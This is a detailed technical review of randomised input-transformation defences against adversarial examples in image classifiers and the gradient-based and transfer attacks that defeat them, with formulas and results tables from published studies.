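| Defence | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | I-FGSM | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
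| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Compression alone recovers most of the lost accuracy. Retraining and voting probably explain much of the rest, since eight retrained networks with fixed quality settings scored 59.9% on the FGSM images, slightly more than SHIELD. The randomness brought no measurable gain here. It was meant to stop an informed attacker from predicting the compression, but the experiments included no such attacker. Das and colleagues knew of two published methods for getting past JPEG's rounding. They doubted that one would work against the randomised version, and advised combining SHIELD with other defences.

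### The barrage

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many weak defences into one, called BaRT. It has 25 transformations in ten groups, which include blurring and denoising filters, JPEG compression, added noise, zooming, swirling and changes of colour or contrast. One transformation deletes some frequencies from the image's Fourier spectrum, which is closely related to the DCT spectrum, and rescales the others by up to 2%. For each image, BaRT chooses up to ten groups, takes one transformation from each, and applies them in random order with random settings. Ten transformations can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, not counting the settings.

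A defence of this kind can classify several transformed copies and combine the results. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, use the rule

g(x) = (1/n) · Σ softmax( f( t(x; θᵢ) ) )

where θᵢ stands for all the random choices in the i-th draw, t applies the chosen transformations, f gives the network's raw scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The defence returns the label with the highest average probability. In their tests this worked better than a majority vote over the n labels.

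NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, written by the project's developers, reports that a ResNet-50 had 0% accuracy under attack without the defence, 16% with five transformations per image and 36% with ten, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 65%. The developers could defeat each transformation on its own every time. They compared the 36% with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network and called BaRT 24 times as accurate as earlier defences. The 1.5% was a weak baseline, as it matches Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 result for an iterative attack on a network trained only on single-step adversarial images.

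The attack on BaRT was also iterative. It used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM, often with a random starting point, and averaged up to 40 random draws per step. With five transformations, raising the number of steps from 40 to 520 lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. Raff and colleagues also found that successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions when BaRT used ten transformations. They concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations. However, an attack that follows poor gradient estimates would produce the same results.

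### Approximate gradients

Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient. If q = 10, raising a coefficient from 41 to 42 leaves the rounded value at 40, so the derivative is zero. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with such steps. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function h had transformed the image:

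∇J(t(x), y) ≈ H(x)ᵀ g

Here g is the gradient at the transformed image, and H(x) is the matrix of derivatives of h. The simplest choice is h(x) = x, which makes H the identity matrix, so the attacker uses g unchanged. This suits JPEG because a compressed image closely resembles the original. Guesmi and Shafique combined BPDA with EOT against JPEG at a fixed quality, and accuracy fell to 0% on all four of their networks at a budget of 4.

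Many of BaRT's transformations change the image more than JPEG does, so Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used its gradient. The network's output can be close to the real output without its gradient being close, contrary to the justification for this method in NVIDIA's account. For example, the function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

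Sitawarin and colleagues found more specific problems. Each output pixel of the imitating network depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but BaRT's zoom cuts as many as 50 pixels from an edge and stretches what is left. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they receive images that earlier transformations have changed. And because the attacker multiplies the derivatives of up to ten transformations together, one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

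To measure the effect, they rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different ways of computing the gradient.

| Gradient used by the attacker | All 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.3 | 65.3 |
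| Identity, h(x) = x | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where available, otherwise BPDA | 25.2 | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1 |

Using exact gradients where available cut accuracy from 52.3% to 25.2%. Even an attack that ignored the transformations when computing the gradient worked better than one that used the trained imitations. BaRT had looked strong largely because the attack used to test it was poor at finding the right direction. These figures do not translate directly into a new score for the original system, which had 1,000 classes and whose code Raff and colleagues could not release.

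### A stronger attack on random transformations

Poorly chosen settings might also have weakened BaRT, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best defence of this type that they could. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each one applied. The table gives the tuned defence's accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack is a standard collection of four attacks designed for models without randomness.

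| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Baseline EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

On Imagenette, the defence has a robust accuracy of about 71% against baseline EOT. Three changes to the attack lower this to 6.3%, which is an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy.

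The first concerns the loss. Baseline EOT computes the usual training loss, cross-entropy, for each random draw and averages the results. The new attack averages the raw scores (logits) first and then maximises

L = (largest average score of a wrong label) − (average score of the true label)

Sitawarin and colleagues chose raw scores partly to avoid the vanishing gradients that softmax can cause. This matters for a random defence because the attack averages gradients over draws of the transformations. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true label. If the network is still 99% sure of the true label under one draw and only 1% sure under another, the second draw counts 99 times as much in the average, though the attack has already succeeded there. The loss on raw scores weights both draws equally.

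The second change uses the defended network's ResNet structure. Each block computes x + r(x), so the signal can pass through the block's layers r or skip them. The attack multiplies the gradient through r by 0.5, which gives more weight to the skip path. Other researchers had devised this trick for transfer attacks.

The third is aggregated momentum. The best decay factor for ordinary momentum varied from one experiment to the next, so the attack keeps B running totals with different decay factors μ and moves along their average:

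v_b ← μ_b · v_b + sign(G), for b = 1 to B

x′ ← x′ + (γ/B) · Σ v_b

Here G is the estimated gradient and γ the step size, and the attacker still clips every pixel to the budget. Sitawarin and colleagues used six totals. Accuracy on Imagenette fell to 23% with aggregated momentum but not the new loss, to 51% with the new loss and the modified gradients but no momentum, and to 6.3% with all three.

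### Gradient variance and the endless ensemble

Sitawarin and colleagues explain these results by the variance of the gradient, meaning how far the estimates from different random draws scatter around their mean. Let σ² be a bound on this variance. For a smooth, convex problem, a standard result on optimisation with noisy gradients puts the error after T steps at the order of

1/T + σ/√T

After many steps the second term dominates, so halving σ lets an attack reach the same error in about a quarter of the steps. A defence with very noisy gradients can therefore withstand a short attack but fail against a longer or less noisy one. In their measurements, baseline EOT had the highest variance and performed worst, while the new loss with modified ResNet gradients had the lowest variance and performed best. They compared only a handful of attacks, and a neural network's loss is not convex, so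 the formula is only a guide.

The variance of the gradients measures how much they disagree. If all gradients have length 1 and any two have an average cosine of c, the squared length of their mean is c and their variance is 1 − c. With c = 0.1, as in the earlier averaging example, noise makes up 90% of each gradient's squared length.

A randomised defence can also be seen as an ensemble with endlessly many members, because each set of random choices θ turns the same network into a slightly different classifier. The attacker computes a perturbation on the members sampled during the attack, but the perturbation must then fool members that were not sampled. An attack with full access to the defence is therefore partly a transfer attack, which suggests that methods for transferring perturbations between networks should also help against random transformations.

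The experiments only partly support this. Of four techniques borrowed from transfer attacks, the modified ResNet gradients helped in every setting, and the other three weakened the attack. One of those three was Dong and colleagues' momentum method, although a more carefully tuned form of momentum was essential.

BaRT's developers also argued that attacking it takes too much computation to be practical. NVIDIA reports that all the attacks in the original tests took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a server for machine learning, and compares the defence to cryptography, where a code is secure if breaking it would take too much computation to attempt. The stronger attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off. At ten draws per step, that comes to about 10,000 gradient computations per image, a third of the number Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against random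 resizing and padding. This takes only a few minutes, so BaRT would not count as secure by the standard of cryptography.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem for the defender during adversarial training, which runs an attack for every training image. Sitawarin and colleagues had enough computing power for only 50 steps per attack. The table compares their results with those of two standard forms of adversarial training, PGD training and TRADES, on networks without randomness. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

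| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the random transformations provided some robustness, and adding adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.3%. Networks with adversarial training alone did better, with similar clean accuracy. On Imagenette, they were more than five times as accurate under attack as the random defence on its own.

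### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues asked whether a better design could avoid these failures. They found a conflict within the approach itself. A classifier F is invariant to a defence's transformations if it gives the same label with and without them:

F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every image x and every random choice θ

A useful defence needs a classifier that is nearly invariant to the transforms, or it would misclassify many ordinary images. Designers usually get this invariance by retraining the network on transformed images. But if the classifier were perfectly invariant, transforming an adversarial image would not change its label either, so the defence would do nothing.

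They illustrate the conflict with a task in which each "image" is a single number x. In one class x is spread around +1 and in the other around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the sign of x to choose the class, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. At first the classifier keeps its boundary at 0. Retraining then moves the boundary to 1 to correct for the noise's mean, and finally the defence takes a majority vote over many draws of the noise.

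Their formulas give the following percentages for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct inputs that stay correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
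| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Accuracy under attack, in the middle column, never rises above that of the undefended classifier. By the measure in the last column, noise appears to make the classifier more robust, and each attempt to restore its clean accuracy reduces that gain. The apparent gain arises because the noise causes errors on inputs close to the decision boundary, which an attack could have flipped anyway, and the measure then excludes those inputs.

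Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off only for this simple setting, but their experiments on Imagenette are consistent with it. They tested a network with up to six BaRT transformations, before and after retraining it on transformed images. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The 29.9% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 is a partial exception, unless a stronger attack would lower it.

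Other randomised defences had too little randomness to reach this trade-off. Gao and colleagues reran published attacks on four defences besides random resizing, using one random draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, with more steps or smaller ones where needed.

They do think random transformations are useful against an attacker who knows little about them and can send only a few queries, because the noise disrupts the search. An attacker with more queries may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and average over them on their own computer. For future defences, they suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands of speech, so that perturbing one part does not affect the others.

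### Attackers who can retry

A randomised classifier may give different answers to the same image, which helps an attacker who needs only one error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker does not have to improve the image between tries. If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, and each try uses fresh random numbers, the chance that it is right N times in a row is

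pᴺ

A deterministic classifier that gets an image right once will get it right every time, but a randomised one can get it wrong on a later try. If an adversarial image has a 5% chance of causing an error on each try, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That chance passes 50% at the 14th try and reaches 95% at the 59th.

The 64% applies to a single image with a 5% chance of error. For a test set with an average error rate of 5%, the figure may be lower, depending on how the errors are spread. If half the images have a 10% chance of error and the other half have none, 20 tries produce an error on about 44% of all the images. If 5% of the images always fail and the rest never do, the figure stays at 5% however many tries are made.

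An incidental result from Sitawarin and colleagues suggests the size of the effect. They excluded attackers who retry from their study and normally scored each adversarial image by its average over ten runs. By that measure, their tuned defence kept 85.5% accuracy against AutoAttack on Imagenette. Accuracy was 77.3% when they counted an image as lost if it was misclassified even once during the attack.

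How much this matters depends on the application. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can often resubmit it without penalty, while a fraudster whose account closes after one failed attempt cannot. Lucas and colleagues limit their argument to cases like the first, where trying again takes little effort and carries little risk.

They also tested whether the randomness helps against a white-box attack. They took three published defences that add random noise and made them deterministic by reusing the same noise for every prediction. Two kept nearly all their robustness. The third, a form of diffusion purification, dropped from 88% accuracy under attack to 67%, but alternating between two fixed noise patterns brought it back to 83%, and three patterns were enough to match the fully random version. An attacker can easily average over three known patterns, so the 88% probably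 reflects the limits of the attack more than the defence's unpredictability.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined random inputs with several predictions from inside one network. They were inspired by the constant small movements of the human eye. For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories), the defence makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and resizes them all to full size. It adds noise before and after resizing, shifts the copies by up to three pixels, slightly alters their contrast and colour, and gives the whole stack to the network at once.

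The network then produces a set of class scores at each of several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an image altered to pass for a car still looked mostly like a dog to the intermediate layers. They combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate.
2. Subtract from each class the highest score that any layer gives it, so that no class can win through one extreme score.
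3. For each class, take the k-th highest of the remaining scores (the third highest in the released code), and choose the class with the largest result.

They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also produced changes people could recognise, such as features of the target class, as researchers had previously seen in robust models.

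In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and strengthened the attack step by step. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
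| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EOT added | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result per image from two attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10 with what was effectively a transfer attack. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed the perturbation on this simpler copy, and applied it to the real defence. This worked better than attacking the defence directly because CrossMax gave misleading gradients. The randomness also caused trouble by producing sharp spikes in the loss around an image, which vanished when they held the random choices fixed. The interpretable perturbations had therefore been a poor guide to robustness.

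Zhang and colleagues' first version wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow by 8 per round, up to 160. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack. They now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

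Fort also replied that a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of its network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test within the proper budget. Even 20% would be well below the 48% first reported. Fort further argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence, because the altered image now looked like the target class to people too. At a lecture, the audience chose "road" for an altered house and "mountain" for an altered sea. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two selected images and the audience had only a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

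### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Guesmi and Shafique's defence, DRIFT, puts four small trained filters in front of an unchanged classifier and uses them at random. The training rewards correct labels and penalises agreement between the filters' gradients, which EOT exploits. Against PGD with EOT at a budget of 4, DRIFT kept between 48.2% and 56.7% accuracy on four networks, while BaRT kept at most 11.2%. The penalties were essential, since filters trained without them on one network scored 75.7% against an attacker unaware of the defence but 3.7% against an informed one.

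A stronger attack would probably do better, for two reasons. First, the attack ran for only 40 steps. Training the gradients to point in different directions raises their variance, and Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps when the variance was high. Second, there are only four filters, so an attacker can compute all four gradients at every step. Even if training made the gradients orthogonal, the mean of four gradients of equal length would have a cosine of 0.5 with each, so a small step along the mean would still raise the loss under every filter.

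*DIGN* (2026) follows a similar idea to *DRIFT* but returns to plain Gaussian noise at the input. It trains the network's internal response to that noise, without explicitly penalising gradients that agree, and scores individual random predictions instead of a vote. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the image slightly in several ways, realign the network's internal features and average them. They report recovering up to 68.1% of the accuracy that attacks on image classifiers had removed.

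Some recent work still relies on arguments that failed for earlier defences. *MOAT* (2026) protects vision transformers against images designed to make them use more computation. It resizes the input at random and rounds values, on the grounds that EOT takes a lot of computation and that rounding blocks gradients. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) instead accepts that attackers can average over randomness, and uses it only during training, when it runs the graphics processor at reduced voltage to introduce random errors. The trained classifier is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by sending it the same image again.

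## Resizing and shifting inside the attack

Random resizing can help attackers as well as defenders. If an attacker randomly resizes the image while computing a perturbation, the perturbation has to work at many sizes, and it tends to fool more networks. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) turned their 2017 defence into this kind of attack, called the diverse inputs method (DIM).

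### The diverse inputs method

DIM adds a random transformation to the momentum attack. For pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, each step works as follows:

1. With probability p, resize the picture to a random size from 299 to 329 and place it at random in a 330 × 330 frame of zeros. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the surrogate's loss on the result and follow the gradient back through the resizing to the original pixels.
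3. Use this gradient in the momentum attack's usual update.

With T for the random transformation, the running total becomes

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(T(xₜ), y) / ‖∇J(T(xₜ), y)‖₁

The usual setting is p = 0.5, and p = 0 gives the plain momentum attack. A higher p improves transfer but makes the attack less successful on the surrogate. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the picture, but resizing and padding transferred best.

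The idea comes from data augmentation, where training on altered copies of each picture keeps a network from memorising details. Xie and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures have decision boundaries of similar shape. A perturbation that withstands small transformations would then lie well inside a misclassified region, where it is more likely to fool other networks. They left testing this hypothesis to later work.

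The table gives their attack success rates in per cent for perturbations computed on Inception-v3 at a budget of 15. All networks classified the 5,000 test pictures correctly without an attack. The last two columns are for networks trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inc-v3ens3 | IncRes-v2ens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 14.8 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
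| I-FGSM with random resizing | 35.5 | 27.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Momentum | 36.6 | 34.5 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| DIM (momentum and resizing) | 63.9 | 59.4 | 14.3 | 7.0 |

Resizing alone helped almost as much as momentum against the undefended networks, and combining them helped far more than either alone. More than 85% of the perturbations still failed against the adversarially trained networks.

Xie and colleagues then attacked the three best defences from the 2017 competition, including their own. They computed each perturbation on eight networks together, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16. One of the eight was IncRes-v2ens, the network used in their own entry, so the first two columns below show how much protection the entry's randomisation added.

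| Attack | IncRes-v2ens alone | Random resizing and padding (2nd place) | Denoiser (1st place) | Mixed transformations (3rd place) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 96.4 | 35.6 | 14.0 | 30.9 |
| Momentum | 95.4 | 45.7 | 14.9 | 46.6 |
| DIM | 92.4 | 69.8 | 20.0 | 64.4 |

The randomisation halved the momentum attack's success rate but reduced DIM's by only about a quarter. The 73.0% average that Xie and colleagues report includes three networks that the attackers had access to. On the three competition entries only, DIM averaged 51.4% and the momentum attack 35.7%.

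### The difference from expectation over transformation

Like DIM, expectation over transformation (EOT) follows gradients through random transformations. EOT draws the transformations from the defence's own distribution and computes the gradients on the victim, so its average gradient estimates the one the attacker needs. DIM uses transformations chosen by the attacker and computes the gradients on a surrogate, so the resulting direction is not guaranteed to be useful against the victim.

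Xie and colleagues list another difference, that DIM uses a single draw per step instead of averaging over several. Momentum makes this difference less important because it adds up the gradients from all the steps. In 2022, experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that one draw per step can be enough for EOT as well.

DIM's transformations closely match those of random resizing and padding, which may explain part of its success against that defence. However, the transformations do not have to match, since DIM also raised the success rate from 46.6% to 64.4% against the third-placed entry, which used JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

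### The translation-invariant method

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) aimed to improve transfer to defended models in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to each network's decision and found that undefended networks relied on similar regions, while defended ones relied on others. A perturbation that works on shifted copies of the picture should depend less on the exact regions the surrogate uses.

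Their translation-invariant method (TIM) therefore maximises a weighted average of the loss over shifted copies:

maximise Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y) over all x′ within the budget

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, with both between −k and k. The weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would make every step 225 times slower.

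Dong and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. By the chain rule, the gradient through a shift is the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same amount. They assume that the gradient at the shifted picture is nearly the same as g, the gradient at the original. The average then needs only shifted copies of g:

Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(g) = W ∗ g

The right-hand side is a convolution. It replaces each value of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so the whole method comes down to blurring the gradient before each step:

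xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y)))

The assumption is hard to justify. If a network were perfectly translation-invariant, so that J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) = J(x, y) for every picture, its gradient would move with the picture. Moving the gradient back would return exactly g, so the average over all shifts would also be g, with no blurring. The approximation instead requires the gradient to stay in place while the picture moves. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss changes little for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this does not test how the gradient changes. TIM's results are therefore better evidence for blurring the gradient than for averaging over shifts.

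### A low-pass filter on the gradient

Blurring the gradient weakens its fine patterns and keeps its broad ones, just as blending pixels does when a picture is resized.

TIM normally uses a Gaussian kernel, with weights proportional to

exp( −(i² + j²) / 2σ² )

Dong and colleagues give σ = k/√3 but also say that the kernel should extend to 3σ, which would require σ = k/3. For k = 7, the two formulas give about 4.0 and 2.3 pixels. The table, calculated from the kernel weights, shows how much of a striped pattern each kernel leaves.

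| Period of the stripes in pixels | σ = 2.3 | σ = 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 2% |
| 8 | 19% | 3% |
| 16 | 66% | 36% |
| 32 | 90% | 79% |

Either way, the kernel almost eliminates patterns with a period of 4 pixels or less, the ones that a one-pixel shift or resize disturbs most. The sign function then turns the blurred gradient into patches of +α and −α. Their sharp edges bring back some high frequencies, but the perturbation as a whole is much smoother than it would be without the blur. Success against five defended models rose as the kernel grew and levelled off at about 15 × 15 pixels.

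For their strongest attack, Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on four undefended networks together, with a budget of 16. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | IncRes-v2ens alone | Random resizing and padding | Denoiser | JPEG compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | 32.8 | 32.8 | 38.6 | 67.7 |
| Momentum with TIM | 69.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 77.2 |
| DIM | 45.9 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
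| DIM with TIM | 78.0 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 83.4 |

TIM roughly doubled the momentum attack's success rate against the first three defences. Combined with DIM, it had an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, without access to any of the defended networks. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, the combination fooled the random resizing and padding defence on 36.8% of images, compared with 13.3% for DIM alone.

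Random resizing and padding gave IncRes-v2ens no measurable protection in this test. Even the momentum attack, which does not account for resizing, was equally successful with and without it. In the test by Xie and colleagues, the same randomisation had cut that attack's success from 95.4% to 45.7%, but those attackers had access to IncRes-v2ens itself. A likely explanation is that random resizing destroys the part of a perturbation that is specific to one network. Perturbations made using other networks contain little that is specific to IncRes-v2ens, so almost all the remaining protection came from adversarial training.

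### Model augmentation

An attacker who lacks several surrogates can imitate them by transforming the input to one. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) call this model augmentation in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. If f is the surrogate and T a transformation that leaves the loss about the same, they treat

f′(x) = f(T(x))

as a new model. For a linear transformation such as resizing, this is more than an analogy. The first layer of a network multiplies the picture by a matrix of weights K. If T multiplies the picture by M first, the first layer computes KMx, so f′ is a network with first-layer weights KM and all its other weights unchanged.

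The transformation should preserve the loss only approximately. If the loss were identical for every picture and its transformed copy, f′ would have the same gradient as f, and the attacker would learn nothing new. A useful transformation keeps the label recognisable but changes the gradient. This is the attacker's version of the conflict between robustness and invariance that Gao and colleagues described for defences.

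Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that the imitation models share all their learned parameters, unlike separately trained networks. Two copies of an image may look different to a person but still produce nearly the same response in the first layers, in which case their gradients are largely redundant.

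Lin and colleagues' own transformation darkens the picture. Their scale-invariant method (SIM) averages the gradients from m copies:

ḡ = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(x/2ⁱ, y), for i = 0 to m − 1

"Scale" here refers to the pixel values, not the picture's size. With the usual m = 5, the copies have full, half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the original brightness. Lin and colleagues found that the average loss of four networks was stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3. The darkest copy, at 0.0625, is below that range. A combination of SIM, DIM, TIM and another form of momentum had an average success rate of 93.5% against adversarially trained models.

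In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) add a faint second picture x″ from another category to each copy:

γ · (x + η · x″)

The mixed images keep the original label y. The mixing strength η is 0.2, and γ takes the same five values as in SIM, so setting η to 0 gives SIM. Blending two images and their labels equally, a common training technique, had reduced success on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and hardly improved transfer.

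The table compares the methods, each with momentum and a budget of 16. The 2021 results come from the Admix experiments, which used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The 2026 results come from Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 benchmark, whose thirteen models include randomised smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of the picture) and diffusion purification.

| Attack | Gradients per step (2021) | Inception-v4 (2021) | IncRes-v2ens (2021) | Average (2026) | Randomised smoothing (2026) | Diffusion purification (2026) |
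| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | 1 | 43.6 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| DIM | 1 | 64.3 | 9.3 | 49.6 | 28.8 | 19.9 |
| TIM | 1 | 48.8 | 13.2 | 38.8 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
| SIM | 5 | 69.4 | 17.3 | 47.9 | 28.3 | 17.7 |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6 | 19.2 | 56.6 | 30.1 | 20.7 |

TIM is barely better than momentum on average, but it is the strongest of the five against the two defences that add noise. This fits the view of TIM as a low-pass filter, since models built to tolerate noise probably rely less on fine detail. Against Swin, an undefended vision transformer, TIM lowered the success rate from 28.1% to 19.0%.

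Admix also used fifteen times as many gradients per step as DIM, so some of its lead may come from extra computation. Liu and colleagues recommend using the same number of transformed copies when comparing such attacks. Newer attacks outperform all five. The best transformation-based attack in the 2026 benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations and averages 91.2%.

### The Scissors Effect

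Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that random resizing helped perturbations from ordinary surrogate networks transfer but weakened those from adversarially trained ones. Many attacks developed since DIM include it by default, on the assumption that more varied inputs always improve transfer.

Jiang and Chen's main experiment used two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard and one with adversarial training. The victims were four undefended networks of other designs, including the recent Swin and ConvNeXt. They ran the momentum attack for ten steps at a budget of 16 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then repeated it five times with resizing at every step, using new random draws each time. Their version of DIM shrinks the picture to between 90% and 100% of its size and pads it back, whereas the original enlarges it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

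| Victim | Standard surrogate | With resizing | Adversarially trained surrogate | With resizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

All eight differences are larger than sampling error can explain. The adversarially trained network remained the better surrogate with resizing, at 65.7% compared with 58.6%.

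A little adversarial training reversed the effect of resizing. Jiang and Chen attacked Swin using ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training budget. Without resizing, the success rate was 88.4% for the network with a training budget of 0.5 and 41.2% for the standard network. Resizing raised the standard network's rate by 13.0 points but lowered the adversarially trained network's by 5.5. The largest drop was 12.5 points, at a training budget of 2. Against ViT, resizing made no clear difference until the training budget reached 2.

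Jiang and Chen also tested resizing and shifting separately, using several adversarially trained surrogates and several standard ones. On the adversarially trained surrogates, resizing lost 9.7 points and shifting lost 2.3. On the standard ones, resizing gained 4.4 points and shifting gained 8.5.

### Noise, displacement and frequency

Jiang and Chen's proposed explanation is a trade-off between variance and bias. A standard network's gradient changes a lot when the picture changes slightly, and averaging over random transformations removes some of this noise. But resizing also introduces bias by moving the gradient away from its original direction. An adversarially trained network has a much steadier gradient, so averaging removes little noise and the bias remains.

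They make this precise with a simple model in which the gradient is a fixed signal plus random noise. Let ρ be the squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. The attack direction's agreement with the signal is then

without resizing: √( ρ / (1 + ρ) )

with resizing: c · √( ρ / (ρ + b) )

Here c is the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and b is the noise-to-signal ratio after resizing divided by the ratio before. For example, if c = 0.9 and b = 0.1, resizing raises the agreement from 0.71 to 0.86 when ρ = 1, but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90 when ρ = 37. As ρ grows, the first expression approaches 1 and the second approaches only c, so resizing lowers the agreement once ρ is large enough.

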